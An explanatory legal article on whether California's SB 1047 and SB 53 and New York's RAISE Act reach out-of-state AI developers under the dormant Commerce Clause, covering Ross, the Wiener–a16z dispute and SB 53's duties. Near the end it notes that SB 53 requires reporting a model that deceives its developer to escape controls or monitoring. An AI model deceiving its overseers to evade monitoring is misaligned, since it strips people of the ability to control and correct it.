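# Commerce Clause Arguments over California's SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

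## The three laws and the constitutional doctrine at issue

California and New York have enacted safety laws for developers of the AI models that require the most computation. These are California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both came after SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

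A developer can train a model in one state and offer it to users in all fifty. Opponents therefore argue that these state laws violate the US Constitution because they burden interstate commerce or regulate conduct outside the state that passed them. Supporters answer that the laws govern companies and products present in the state.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The legislature passed it on 29 August, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted his concern about which models it covered.

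The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived by AGORA, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, and to some expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to set up cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", which included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety,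 the state's Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) recounts that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured support after winning some amendments. Among other objections, OpenAI argued that national security risks called for federal rather than state action.

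Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, on 29 September 2025. Its effective date is 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

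The definitions in SB 53 matter for everything that follows, because New York later adopted them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text:

- A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. (A foundation model is one with broad training data and general-purpose output that users can adapt to many different tasks.)
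- A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.
- To **deploy** a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count.

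A company can therefore become a frontier developer by starting a training run, before it has sold anything. None of the four definitions refers to a location.

SB 53's duties are lighter than those in SB 1047. A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of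 discovering them. Large developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

SB 53 regulates conduct indirectly, by making it illegal for a large developer to fail to follow its own framework. It does not ban releasing a dangerous model or require developers to hire an auditor.

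The New York law has a more complicated history, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating a "chapter amendment", a follow-up bill that revises a law soon after its signing. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

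The two versions differ so much that an argument about one may not hold for the other. The June 2025 text would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, summarised critical harm as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The text also set a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The amendment dropped that threshold and replaced much of the text with California's language, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

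The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The act also expressly applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

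### The dormant Commerce Clause

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. A federal statute passed under that power preempts, or displaces, state laws that conflict with it. Judges have also inferred from the same power a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even when Congress has passed no statute. A company can therefore invoke it against a state AI law without pointing to a federal one.

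The doctrine has three strands. The oldest and most secure is the rule against **discrimination**, which bars a state from favouring its own businesses by burdening competitors from elsewhere. Before the Constitution, Rhode Island taxed imported New England rum and Virginia taxed vessels arriving from other states, and courts have treated such protectionism as the main harm to prevent ever since. In *Baldwin v. G. A. F. Seelig* (1935), the Supreme Court refused to enforce New York laws that kept out-of-state milk off the market unless the farmers had received New York's minimum price. The laws worked like a tariff because they took away any cost advantage out-of-state farmers might have had.

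The **excessive burden** strand covers laws that treat locals and outsiders alike. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), known as *Pike* balancing, a court upholds such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In *Pike*, the Court struck down an order requiring a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, which would have meant building an unneeded $200,000 packing plant. Challengers seldom win under this test unless the law also shows signs of protectionism or interferes with interstate transport. For instance, the Court has struck down an Illinois rule requiring trucks to have a particular mudguard, which hauliers would have had to fit at the state line.

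**Extraterritoriality** is the most disputed strand. Several opinions contain language condemning state laws whose "practical effect" is to control commerce wholly outside the state. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court used such language against a Connecticut law that required out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states. Read at its broadest, the phrase would endanger many state laws, since a company often finds it cheaper to change its whole business than to run a separate one for a single state. In the leading modern case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the main issue before the Court was whether to read the phrase that broadly.

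### The pork case

In 2018, about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs confined too tightly to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from those pigs' immediate offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the farms that had to change were outside California.

Two trade groups, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued, alleging that compliance would raise production costs by more than $13 per pig, or 9.2% at the farm level, and require between $290 million and $348 million in new capital. They conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and out-of-state producers alike, and so gave up the discrimination argument. The trial court dismissed the complaint, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals affirmed, as did the Supreme Court on 11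 May 2023. Because there was no trial, the cost figures are the producers' allegations, and the justices considered whether those allegations, if true, amounted to a constitutional violation.

The producers argued first that earlier cases had established an "almost per se" rule against state laws with the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, reviewed *Baldwin*, *Healy* and a similar case about liquor prices and found protectionism in each. He wrote that the language about practical effects described laws that tied in-state prices to out-of-state prices to deprive outsiders of a competitive advantage. He also noted that income taxes lead people to move, environmental rules influence where companies build factories, and libel, securities, franchise and tort laws all change behaviour across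 state lines. In a connected national market, he wrote, "many (maybe most)" state laws have the effect that the producers wanted to forbid.

This defeats the simplest extraterritorial argument against a state AI law, that a developer will end up changing its practices nationwide, but it leaves a narrower argument available. Gorsuch accepted that courts must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins, and he pointed to other parts of the Constitution that bear on the question, including the Due Process Clause and the Full Faith and Credit Clause. He also distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) without rejecting it. In that case, a plurality of the Court refused to enforce an Illinois law on corporate takeovers because it directly regulated transactions that took place wholly outside Illinois, between people with no connection to the state. Gorsuch wrote that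 Proposition 12 was different because it governed only products that companies choose to sell within California. An opponent of a frontier AI law would therefore do best to show that it resembles the Illinois statute.

The producers also argued that Proposition 12 failed *Pike* balancing, and on this question the Court fractured. The justices disagreed about whether a court can weigh economic costs against a benefit such as the prevention of cruelty. They also disagreed about whether the complaint had described a substantial burden on interstate commerce, which a challenger must show before any weighing begins.

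| Justices | Can courts do the weighing? | Did the complaint allege a substantial burden? | Vote on the *Pike* claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Return to the lower court |

Six justices thus agreed with the producers on the weighing and five on the burden, but the producers lost 5–4 because only four agreed with them on both.

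Gorsuch, borrowing from Justice Antonin Scalia, compared the weighing to deciding whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that courts often compare unlike things, such as a patient's privacy and society's interest in a surgical search for evidence. Justice Amy Coney Barrett sided with Gorsuch on this point because she thought no court could weigh California's moral judgment against dollars and cents. She would have let the claim proceed if the two sides had been comparable. Her vote may therefore be open in a case about a safety law, because a court might try to count the law's benefits in lives saved or damage avoided.

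The disagreement over the burden was about how much choice the producers had. Gorsuch, joined on this point by Justices Clarence Thomas, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, wrote that a producer could give all its pigs the required space, keep a separate supply of compliant pork for California, or leave the California market. He compared the case with *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), in which the Court upheld a ban on oil producers running retail petrol stations. Maryland had no oil producers of its own, so the ban affected only out-of-state producers, but other interstate companies could take over the business. On this view, the dormant Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not any particular firm's way of operating. The pork producers stated in their own complaint that 28% of the industry already used some form of group housing, and some smaller farms told the Court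 that they welcomed the opportunity.

Roberts thought this overlooked the most important allegation. A single pig becomes many cuts of meat, which processors sell in different states. According to the complaint, farmers would have to comply even if they did not want to sell in California, because they could not control where the cuts ended up. Justice Brett Kavanaugh went further, arguing that California was imposing its policy on the rest of the country. He considered it nearly impossible in practice to separate individual pigs by destination, and he thought California, with 13% of the consumer pork market, was too big for many producers to abandon. Gorsuch answered that if market size made the difference, voters in small states would have more power to regulate sales at home than voters in large ones.

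Only four justices supported the three-option passage, although Kavanaugh, who disagreed with it, described it as the controlling precedent on the *Pike* claim. But a majority endorsed the more general point at the start of Gorsuch's opinion, that companies choosing to sell in several states must normally obey the laws of each. A majority also joined his closing warning that courts should use the dormant Commerce Clause against state laws with "extreme caution".

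*Ross* therefore helps the defenders of state AI laws a good deal, with two reservations. Six justices left *Pike* balancing available for challenges to laws that do not discriminate, so a better-pleaded complaint could get further than the pork producers' did. Also, Proposition 12 regulated a product at the point of sale, while the frontier AI laws also place duties on the developer as a company, including for models it uses only internally. Lower court rulings that apply *Ross* to climate disclosure and drug pricing laws give some idea of how much these reservations matter.

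### Coverage, jurisdiction and constitutionality

People who say a state "cannot regulate" an out-of-state AI company may mean any of three things, and participants in the debate often conflate them.

They may mean that the statute, properly read, does not cover the company. Under the presumption against extraterritorial application, courts read a state statute as not governing conduct outside the state unless the statute indicates otherwise. The presumption is a rule of interpretation, so a legislature can overcome it with clear wording, and a court that applies it narrows the statute without striking down any part of it.

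They may mean that the state has no jurisdiction over the company. That depends less on the statute's text than on the company's ties to the state, such as offices, employees, contracts or paying customers. Without sufficient ties, the Due Process Clause prevents the state's courts from entering a binding judgment against the company, even if the statute's text clearly covers the company.

Or they may mean that the Constitution forbids applying the statute to the company, even though the statute covers it and the courts have jurisdiction over it. Dormant Commerce Clause arguments are of this kind. A business with a large office in San Francisco is clearly subject to the jurisdiction of California's courts, but it could still argue that a particular California rule discriminates against interstate commerce or burdens it excessively.

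Suppose a company in Texas trains a frontier model there and sells access to customers in California. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, without mentioning location, so read literally it covers the company. A court would have to decide whether the presumption against extraterritoriality narrows that reading. The sales probably give California's courts jurisdiction over related disputes. The constitutional question is then whether the case is closer to the sale of pork in California, as in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, or to a takeover conducted entirely outside Illinois, as in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.*

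If the same company keeps its model out of New York, so that nobody develops, deploys or operates any part of it there, the RAISE Act by its own terms does not apply. A court would then not need to reach the Commerce Clause.

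## SB 1047 and the 2024 dispute over whom the bill would reach

In the summer of 2024, Senator Scott Wiener and two prominent technology investors argued publicly about whether SB 1047 covered companies outside California. The investors said it did not, while Wiener, the bill's author, said it covered any developer doing business in the state. The bill's text did not mention doing business in California or otherwise tie a developer to the state. SB 53 also defines its developers without mentioning a place, so the dispute is still relevant.

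### Y Combinator's objection and Wiener's reply

In June 2024, the San Francisco start-up accelerator Y Combinator and a group of AI companies signed an open letter against the bill. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported the letter on 24 June, days after legislators had amended the bill. The signatories opposed making developers liable for other people's misuse of AI, and they expected technical progress to make any fixed threshold of computing power arbitrary. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, they also complained that companies outside California would not face the same rules.

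Y Combinator had written that non-Californian companies would be "free from this burden as written", which would give developers a "massive incentive" to leave the state. Wiener (2024) rejected this complaint in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter dated 1 July to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had made similar claims. He replied that the bill, like the state's privacy laws, applied to any developer "doing business in California", wherever its headquarters were. A large lab could therefore escape the bill only by giving up business in the world's fifth-largest economy.

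Y Combinator's policy argument assumed that California would not regulate companies outside the state. A company asking a court to strike down the bill for regulating activity in other states would have to argue the opposite. Wiener's answer depended on his reading that the bill covered everyone who did business in California, which meant a developer would gain nothing by relocating. If the bill covered only work done in California, a lab could move its training to Nevada and keep its Californian customers.

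The comparison with privacy law helped Wiener less than he suggested. The California Consumer Privacy Act defines the businesses it regulates partly by whether they do business in the state. SB 1047 defined developers without regard to where they were or did business. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill for a hearing on 18 June, two weeks before Wiener's letter. It described a developer as a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, or who fine-tuned an existing model with enough computing power.

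### The constitutional argument from a16z

The reply from a16z (2024) is a 14-page letter dated 2 August and signed by the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm had an obvious interest in the outcome because it had investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Most of the letter is about costs to start-ups, liability and vague wording, and the constitutional argument takes up about a page.

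In part of that page, the firm applied the *Pike* test, which weighs a law's burdens on interstate commerce against its local benefits. It called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". It correctly added that a majority of the Supreme Court had recently reaffirmed the test in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, although the pork producers lost that case.

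To show that SB 1047's benefits were small, a16z pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. This is a weak reason because those laws punish attackers, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions so that their models did not help attackers. A court might still doubt that the precautions would work.

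The evidence of burdens was more detailed, though little of it concerned interstate commerce. In its letter, the firm described the expense of audits and safety protocols, the lack of agreed safety tests, and the size of the penalties. These are costs to developers, and four justices in *Ross* thought that costs to particular firms did not substantially burden interstate commerce if other firms could take over the business. The firm also warned that companies relying on a model could suddenly lose access if California's Attorney General had it shut down. That harm comes closer to what the doctrine requires, since a popular model has customers in every state.

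The letter also predicted harm to California's economy, citing decisions by Apple, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tesla to expand in or move to other states. Even if the prediction was right, it gives little support to a Commerce Clause claim. Californians who lose jobs to Texas can vote for different legislators, while the dormant Commerce Clause mainly protects people in other states, who can't vote in California.

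In its remaining constitutional argument, a16z said that a state's legislative power ends at its borders and that courts presume state statutes do not apply beyond them. Contradicting Wiener, it said that nothing in the bill required a developer to do business in California, deal with Californians or "interact with the state in any way". It concluded that the bill would not regulate developers elsewhere, and that developers could avoid its burdens by leaving California.

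This passage conflates a constitutional limit with a rule of interpretation. The firm's conclusion that the bill would not reach developers outside California follows from the presumption against extraterritorial application, which is a rule of interpretation. But if that presumption confines the bill to California, the bill does not exceed the state's territorial power.

### What the final text contained

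Legislators amended the bill twice, on 19 and 22 August, after a16z complained that it did not require a link to California. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, the version of 20 June was current when Wiener wrote, and the version of 3 July was current when a16z replied. The text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), includes the August changes but still does not require a link to California.

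SB 1047 defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", including by expensive fine-tuning. A person could be any individual, company or other nongovernmental group, and whether a model was covered depended on computing power and cost. The ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model applied to "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use", but the bill did not specify where the public had to be. Read literally, it imposed the same duties on a company that trained a model in Texas and released it only in Japan as on a company in San Francisco.

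The bill's rules for data centres were just as broad. They applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", which meant a group of machines with very fast connections and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to do the following:

- identify the customer and record how it paid
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model
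- keep the internet addresses it used and the times it connected
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down the computing resources promptly.

The text did not require the machines, the operator or the customer to be in California. A data centre in Virginia renting computers to a company in Ohio would have fallen within its words. Although a16z concentrated on developers, this part of the bill probably came closest to the Illinois takeover law in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.*

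The penalties had no territorial limit either. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty based on a share of a model's computing cost, wherever the training took place. The violation had to cause harm or threaten public safety, but the bill did not require the harm or threat to occur in California. An operator of a computing cluster would have faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations.

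SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would severely harm security, public health or safety "in the state". This wording mattered for only one kind of critical harm, cyberattacks on infrastructure. The infrastructure could be outside California if its loss would cause such harm in the state, as with a Nevada power plant that supplies California. The bill tied none of the other kinds of critical harm to California. The infrastructure wording affected which harms a developer had to guard against, but did not limit who counted as a developer.

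Two clauses near the end of the bill might have influenced a court. The first required courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. California could have used it to argue for broad coverage, but the argument would not have been strong because the clause did not mention conduct outside the state. The second, a severability clause, would have kept the rest of the act in force if a court found some applications invalid. A successful challenge by a developer with no ties to California would therefore probably have left the act in force for developers in San Francisco.

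### Shutdown orders and the August amendments

The bill's shutdown provisions could have reached well beyond California, because an order to shut down a model can affect users everywhere. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version let the Attorney General ask a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Foley's *California Dreamin’* (2024) described similar powers in July.

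Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the organisations sponsoring the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August text no longer named shutdown and deletion as remedies. This probably made less difference than it seems, because the final bill still allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge could presumably have ordered a shutdown in an extreme case. Customers in other states would then have lost the model too, unless the order applied only to service in California.

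The final text also changed what a developer had to be able to shut down. a16z had complained that the requirement covered all copies of the original model, whether or not the developer controlled them. The complaint had some basis, because the June definition applied the developer-control limit only to derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions. The final text extended that limit to the model itself, so developers would not have had to be able to shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

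Legislators fixed wording that a16z had criticised and removed the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications, another of its complaints. But Calvin's list of amendments included no change to the bill's territorial reach. An *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of the August text stated that only developers and operators of computing clusters had obligations, apart from a rule against contractors retaliating against whistleblowers. It specified no connection to California for any of them.

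Supporters nevertheless repeated Wiener's claim. Later in August, Sunny Gandhi, vice-president for political affairs at Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote to critics in Congress. *Setting the Record Straight* told them that the bill would apply to all companies doing business in California and that a company could avoid it only by leaving the market. The sponsors may have thought that the missing words would make little difference in practice, since California's courts have no jurisdiction over a company without sufficient ties to the state. But a court applying the presumption would look in the statute for a statement of whom the legislature meant to cover.

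### Which objections survive each reading

A court could have read the bill literally, as covering anyone in the world who trained a covered model. It could instead have used the presumption to limit the bill to conduct in California, or accepted Wiener's account that it covered developers anywhere that did business in the state. The constitutional objections to the bill depend heavily on which reading the court adopts.

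The extraterritoriality objection is strongest if the bill is read literally. A developer that trained a model in Texas and kept it away from Californians could argue that California was directly regulating conduct wholly outside the state. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a later industry memo, makes a similar argument. It says that laws regulating conduct generally, without separating in-state from out-of-state conduct, may be unconstitutional when applied outside the state, though it treats the point as unsettled. The argument would help only a developer with little or no connection to California, which a company selling to millions of Californians could not honestly claim to be. The objection might therefore have protected a few companies, but it would not have invalidated the bill.

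If the presumption confined the bill to conduct in California, the extraterritoriality objection would disappear. The firm could still make its claim under *Pike*, because a law can burden interstate commerce by regulating activity within the state, as the packing order in *Pike* did. To that extent, a16z did not contradict itself. But that order forced work into the state that issued it, while SB 1047, as a16z described it, would have pushed work out of California. A developer that could avoid the law by training its models in another state would have trouble showing that the law heavily burdened the national market.

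The claim by a16z that the bill's burden on interstate commerce is "tremendous" is easier to defend if the bill reaches developers across the country. Its claim that the benefits are "essentially nil" is easier to defend if developers outside California can ignore the bill, since it would then do less to protect Californians from dangerous models. The burden and the possible safety benefit both increase with coverage, so each assumption weakens the other claim. A lawyer may argue alternative readings in the same case, but *Pike* requires a court to compare the burden and benefit of one law under one interpretation.

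It is also hard to decide what counts as conduct in California. A Texas company that offers its model to customers in Los Angeles is acting in California, even if it trained the model in Texas. A court might have applied the bill's rules on releasing models to that company but not the rules on training them. In that case, a16z was too quick to conclude that a developer could avoid the bill by moving. The developer would also have had to give up its Californian users, which is close to what Wiener had said.

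Wiener's reading would have been the easiest to defend. An out-of-state company would have had duties because it chose to do business in California, much as the pork producers had to meet the state's standards to sell there. In *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected an extraterritoriality claim against California statutes that barred people who invested in out-of-state casinos from holding certain state licences. The court reasoned that the statutes placed a condition on business inside California and did not regulate wholly out-of-state conduct. A federal judge also dismissed extraterritoriality claims in a challenge to climate disclosure laws covering companies that do business in California, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*.

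The analogy with pork is imperfect, though, because California's pork law applied only to meat sold in California, and producers could raise other pigs however they liked. Under Wiener's reading, a developer with Californian customers would have had to follow SB 1047 for every covered model, including one it never offered in the state. a16z made a related objection, that the bill applied to developers who never sold their models at all. A challenger could have argued that selling one product in California should not give the state control over a different product made and sold elsewhere.

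Wiener would have needed to add very little to the bill to support his reading. It could have defined a developer as a person *doing business in this state* that performs the initial training of a covered model, *whether inside or outside this state*. The first phrase would have excluded companies with no connection to California. The second would have rebutted the presumption against extraterritoriality. Without it, a court might have used "doing business" to identify the companies covered but still limited their duties to work done in California. The rules for data centres would have needed the same changes. The legislature could have made the bill legally safer still by limiting the duties to models available to people in California, but the bill would then not have covered dangerous models that a company kept for internal use.

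Without such words, Wiener's letter would have been weak support in court. California judges look mainly at the text and at materials the whole legislature considered, and give little weight to one legislator's description of a bill.

a16z's later post, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, makes a more consistent argument. It acknowledges that a recent Supreme Court ruling narrowed the doctrine, and objects to state AI proposals whose costs outside the state substantially outweigh their benefits inside it. This argument treats extraterritorial effects as part of the burden in *Pike* balancing. It also assumes that the laws affect developers in other states, which a16z had denied about SB 1047 when it predicted that developers would leave California.

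### What other opponents argued

Most of the bill's other opponents made policy arguments. In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), warned of a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules and of start-ups leaving California, and complained of burdens "without proportional safety benefits". That phrase resembles the comparison in *Pike*, but the letter did not mention the Constitution. The NVCA also argued that the bill could leave Californians exposed to dangerous models from outside the state's jurisdiction, which makes sense only if the bill would not reach those models' developers. In its September letter asking Newsom for a veto, the NVCA again called for national consistency and warned that investment would go elsewhere.

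Engine (2024), an advocacy group for start-ups, had similar worries about a patchwork of laws and about developers moving their work out of California. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* raised the same worries and warned that losing even a few start-ups would damage the state's budget. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce shared these worries and was especially concerned about open-source models. In *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (SIIA, 2024), the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association asked California to let federal agencies lead, but did not argue that the Constitution required it to.

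In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight organisations objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and that the harms it targeted were theoretical. The letter contained no constitutional objection, though NetChoice, a trade association that regularly sues California over its internet laws, would have known how to raise one.

Some opponents argued that the bill was unconstitutional on free speech grounds. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called the bill a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it is published, because courts have treated computer code as speech. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute had made a related case in May in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024), relying on appeals court decisions from disputes over encryption software. He also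 reported a preemption concern that the bill's rules for data centres conflicted with the federal Stored Communications Act, which limits how governments can obtain customer information from online services. Neither Chamber of Progress nor Rinehart invoked the dormant Commerce Clause.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes their objection that developers could not reasonably control everything users did with open-source software. According to Gandhi, they also feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Gandhi answered that Congress could preempt California's law with its own if it disliked state regulation.

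Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, came closer to an argument about state power in another letter on 19 August. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) noted that they had defended California's privacy and clean air rules against federal preemption, but thought the federal interest in AI safety was substantial enough that the state should defer to Congress. They did not claim that the Constitution barred California from acting.

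They also pointed out that if California restricted the release of an open-weight model, someone could publish it in another state and Californians could download it. This matters for *Pike* balancing because it reduces the law's local benefit, by an amount that again depends on the bill's reach. On Wiener's reading, the Attorney General could have sued an out-of-state publisher that did business in California, but would have had little power over one that did not.

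### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom raised no Commerce Clause or other constitutional objection. He mainly criticised the bill for choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, while the largest ones would face strict rules even when performing basic functions. He wanted regulation to consider where people used a system and whether it handled sensitive data or critical decisions.

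He also disagreed with opponents who thought California should leave the subject to the federal government. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) records that Lofgren praised the veto but maintained that the issue belonged at the federal level. Because the bill never took effect, no court decided whether Wiener or a16z had read it correctly.

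## SB 53 and the question of which developers California can regulate

Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, left open the gap that he and a16z had argued about. The law does not limit its coverage to developers with an office, a customer or a computer in California. Since 1 January 2026, companies outside the state have had to work out for themselves whether it covers them.

### The enacted wording

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines frontier models and frontier developers in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code and sets out most of the developers' duties in section 22757.12. Neither section mentions a place. Later sections on incident reports, penalties and yearly reviews of the definitions refer to California agencies, but they don't limit which developers must deal with them.

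The whistleblower provisions, which the act added to the Labor Code, come closest to limiting which developers the act covers. An employee can ask for an injunction in any county where the alleged violation occurred, or where the person responsible "resides or transacts business". But that phrase only determines where in California the case can be heard, not who must obey the law.

The California legislature had already put a territorial limit in an older law on training data, which SB 53's digest describes as covering AI systems "made publicly available to Californians for use". SB 53's own provisions contain no such phrase. They exempt developers where federal law preempts the act or where the act strictly conflicts with a federal contract, but not where the work takes place in another state.

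SB 53 has no "doing business" clause or similar limit, though some summaries suggest one. Alston & Bird's *California Focuses on Large AI Models* says the law covers developers of sophisticated systems "made available to users in California". Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) used nearly the same condition, and Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) addressed its advice to companies that do business in the state. These summaries may correctly predict how California will enforce the law. But SB 53 would also cover a San Francisco company that trained a frontier model and never released it, even though that company would have no users in California.

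Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, and expects the state to enforce it against companies that sell AI products there.

The legislature could still add a limit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider how easily a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check, but the statute does not require it to consider a company's connection to California.

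### Where the regulated conduct happens

A court deciding how far SB 53 extends would have to determine where the regulated conduct takes place, which varies from duty to duty.

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must address ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. Anyone in California can read the framework, but the company must follow it wherever it trains, tests and secures its models. The framework must also cover all the developer's frontier models, including any it has never offered in California. The duty to follow the framework therefore governs work in other states more directly than any other part of SB 53. However, each developer chooses its own commitments and can revise them if it publishes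 the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

A developer must publish the transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer must give only seven basic items, such as the release date, the supported languages and a way to contact the company. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information. The definition of "deploy" has no geographic limit, so on a literal reading, a release in Japan alone would trigger the duty.

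Developers must send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The use and the assessment can both take place outside California. The provision covers "any assessment" a developer has made, so it does not by itself require one, though the developer's framework must explain how it assesses and manages these risks.

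Developers must report incidents to the same office, wherever the incidents happen. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Such deception could happen entirely on a company's servers in Texas. If an incident poses an imminent danger to life, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, not necessarily a Californian one, within 24 hours.

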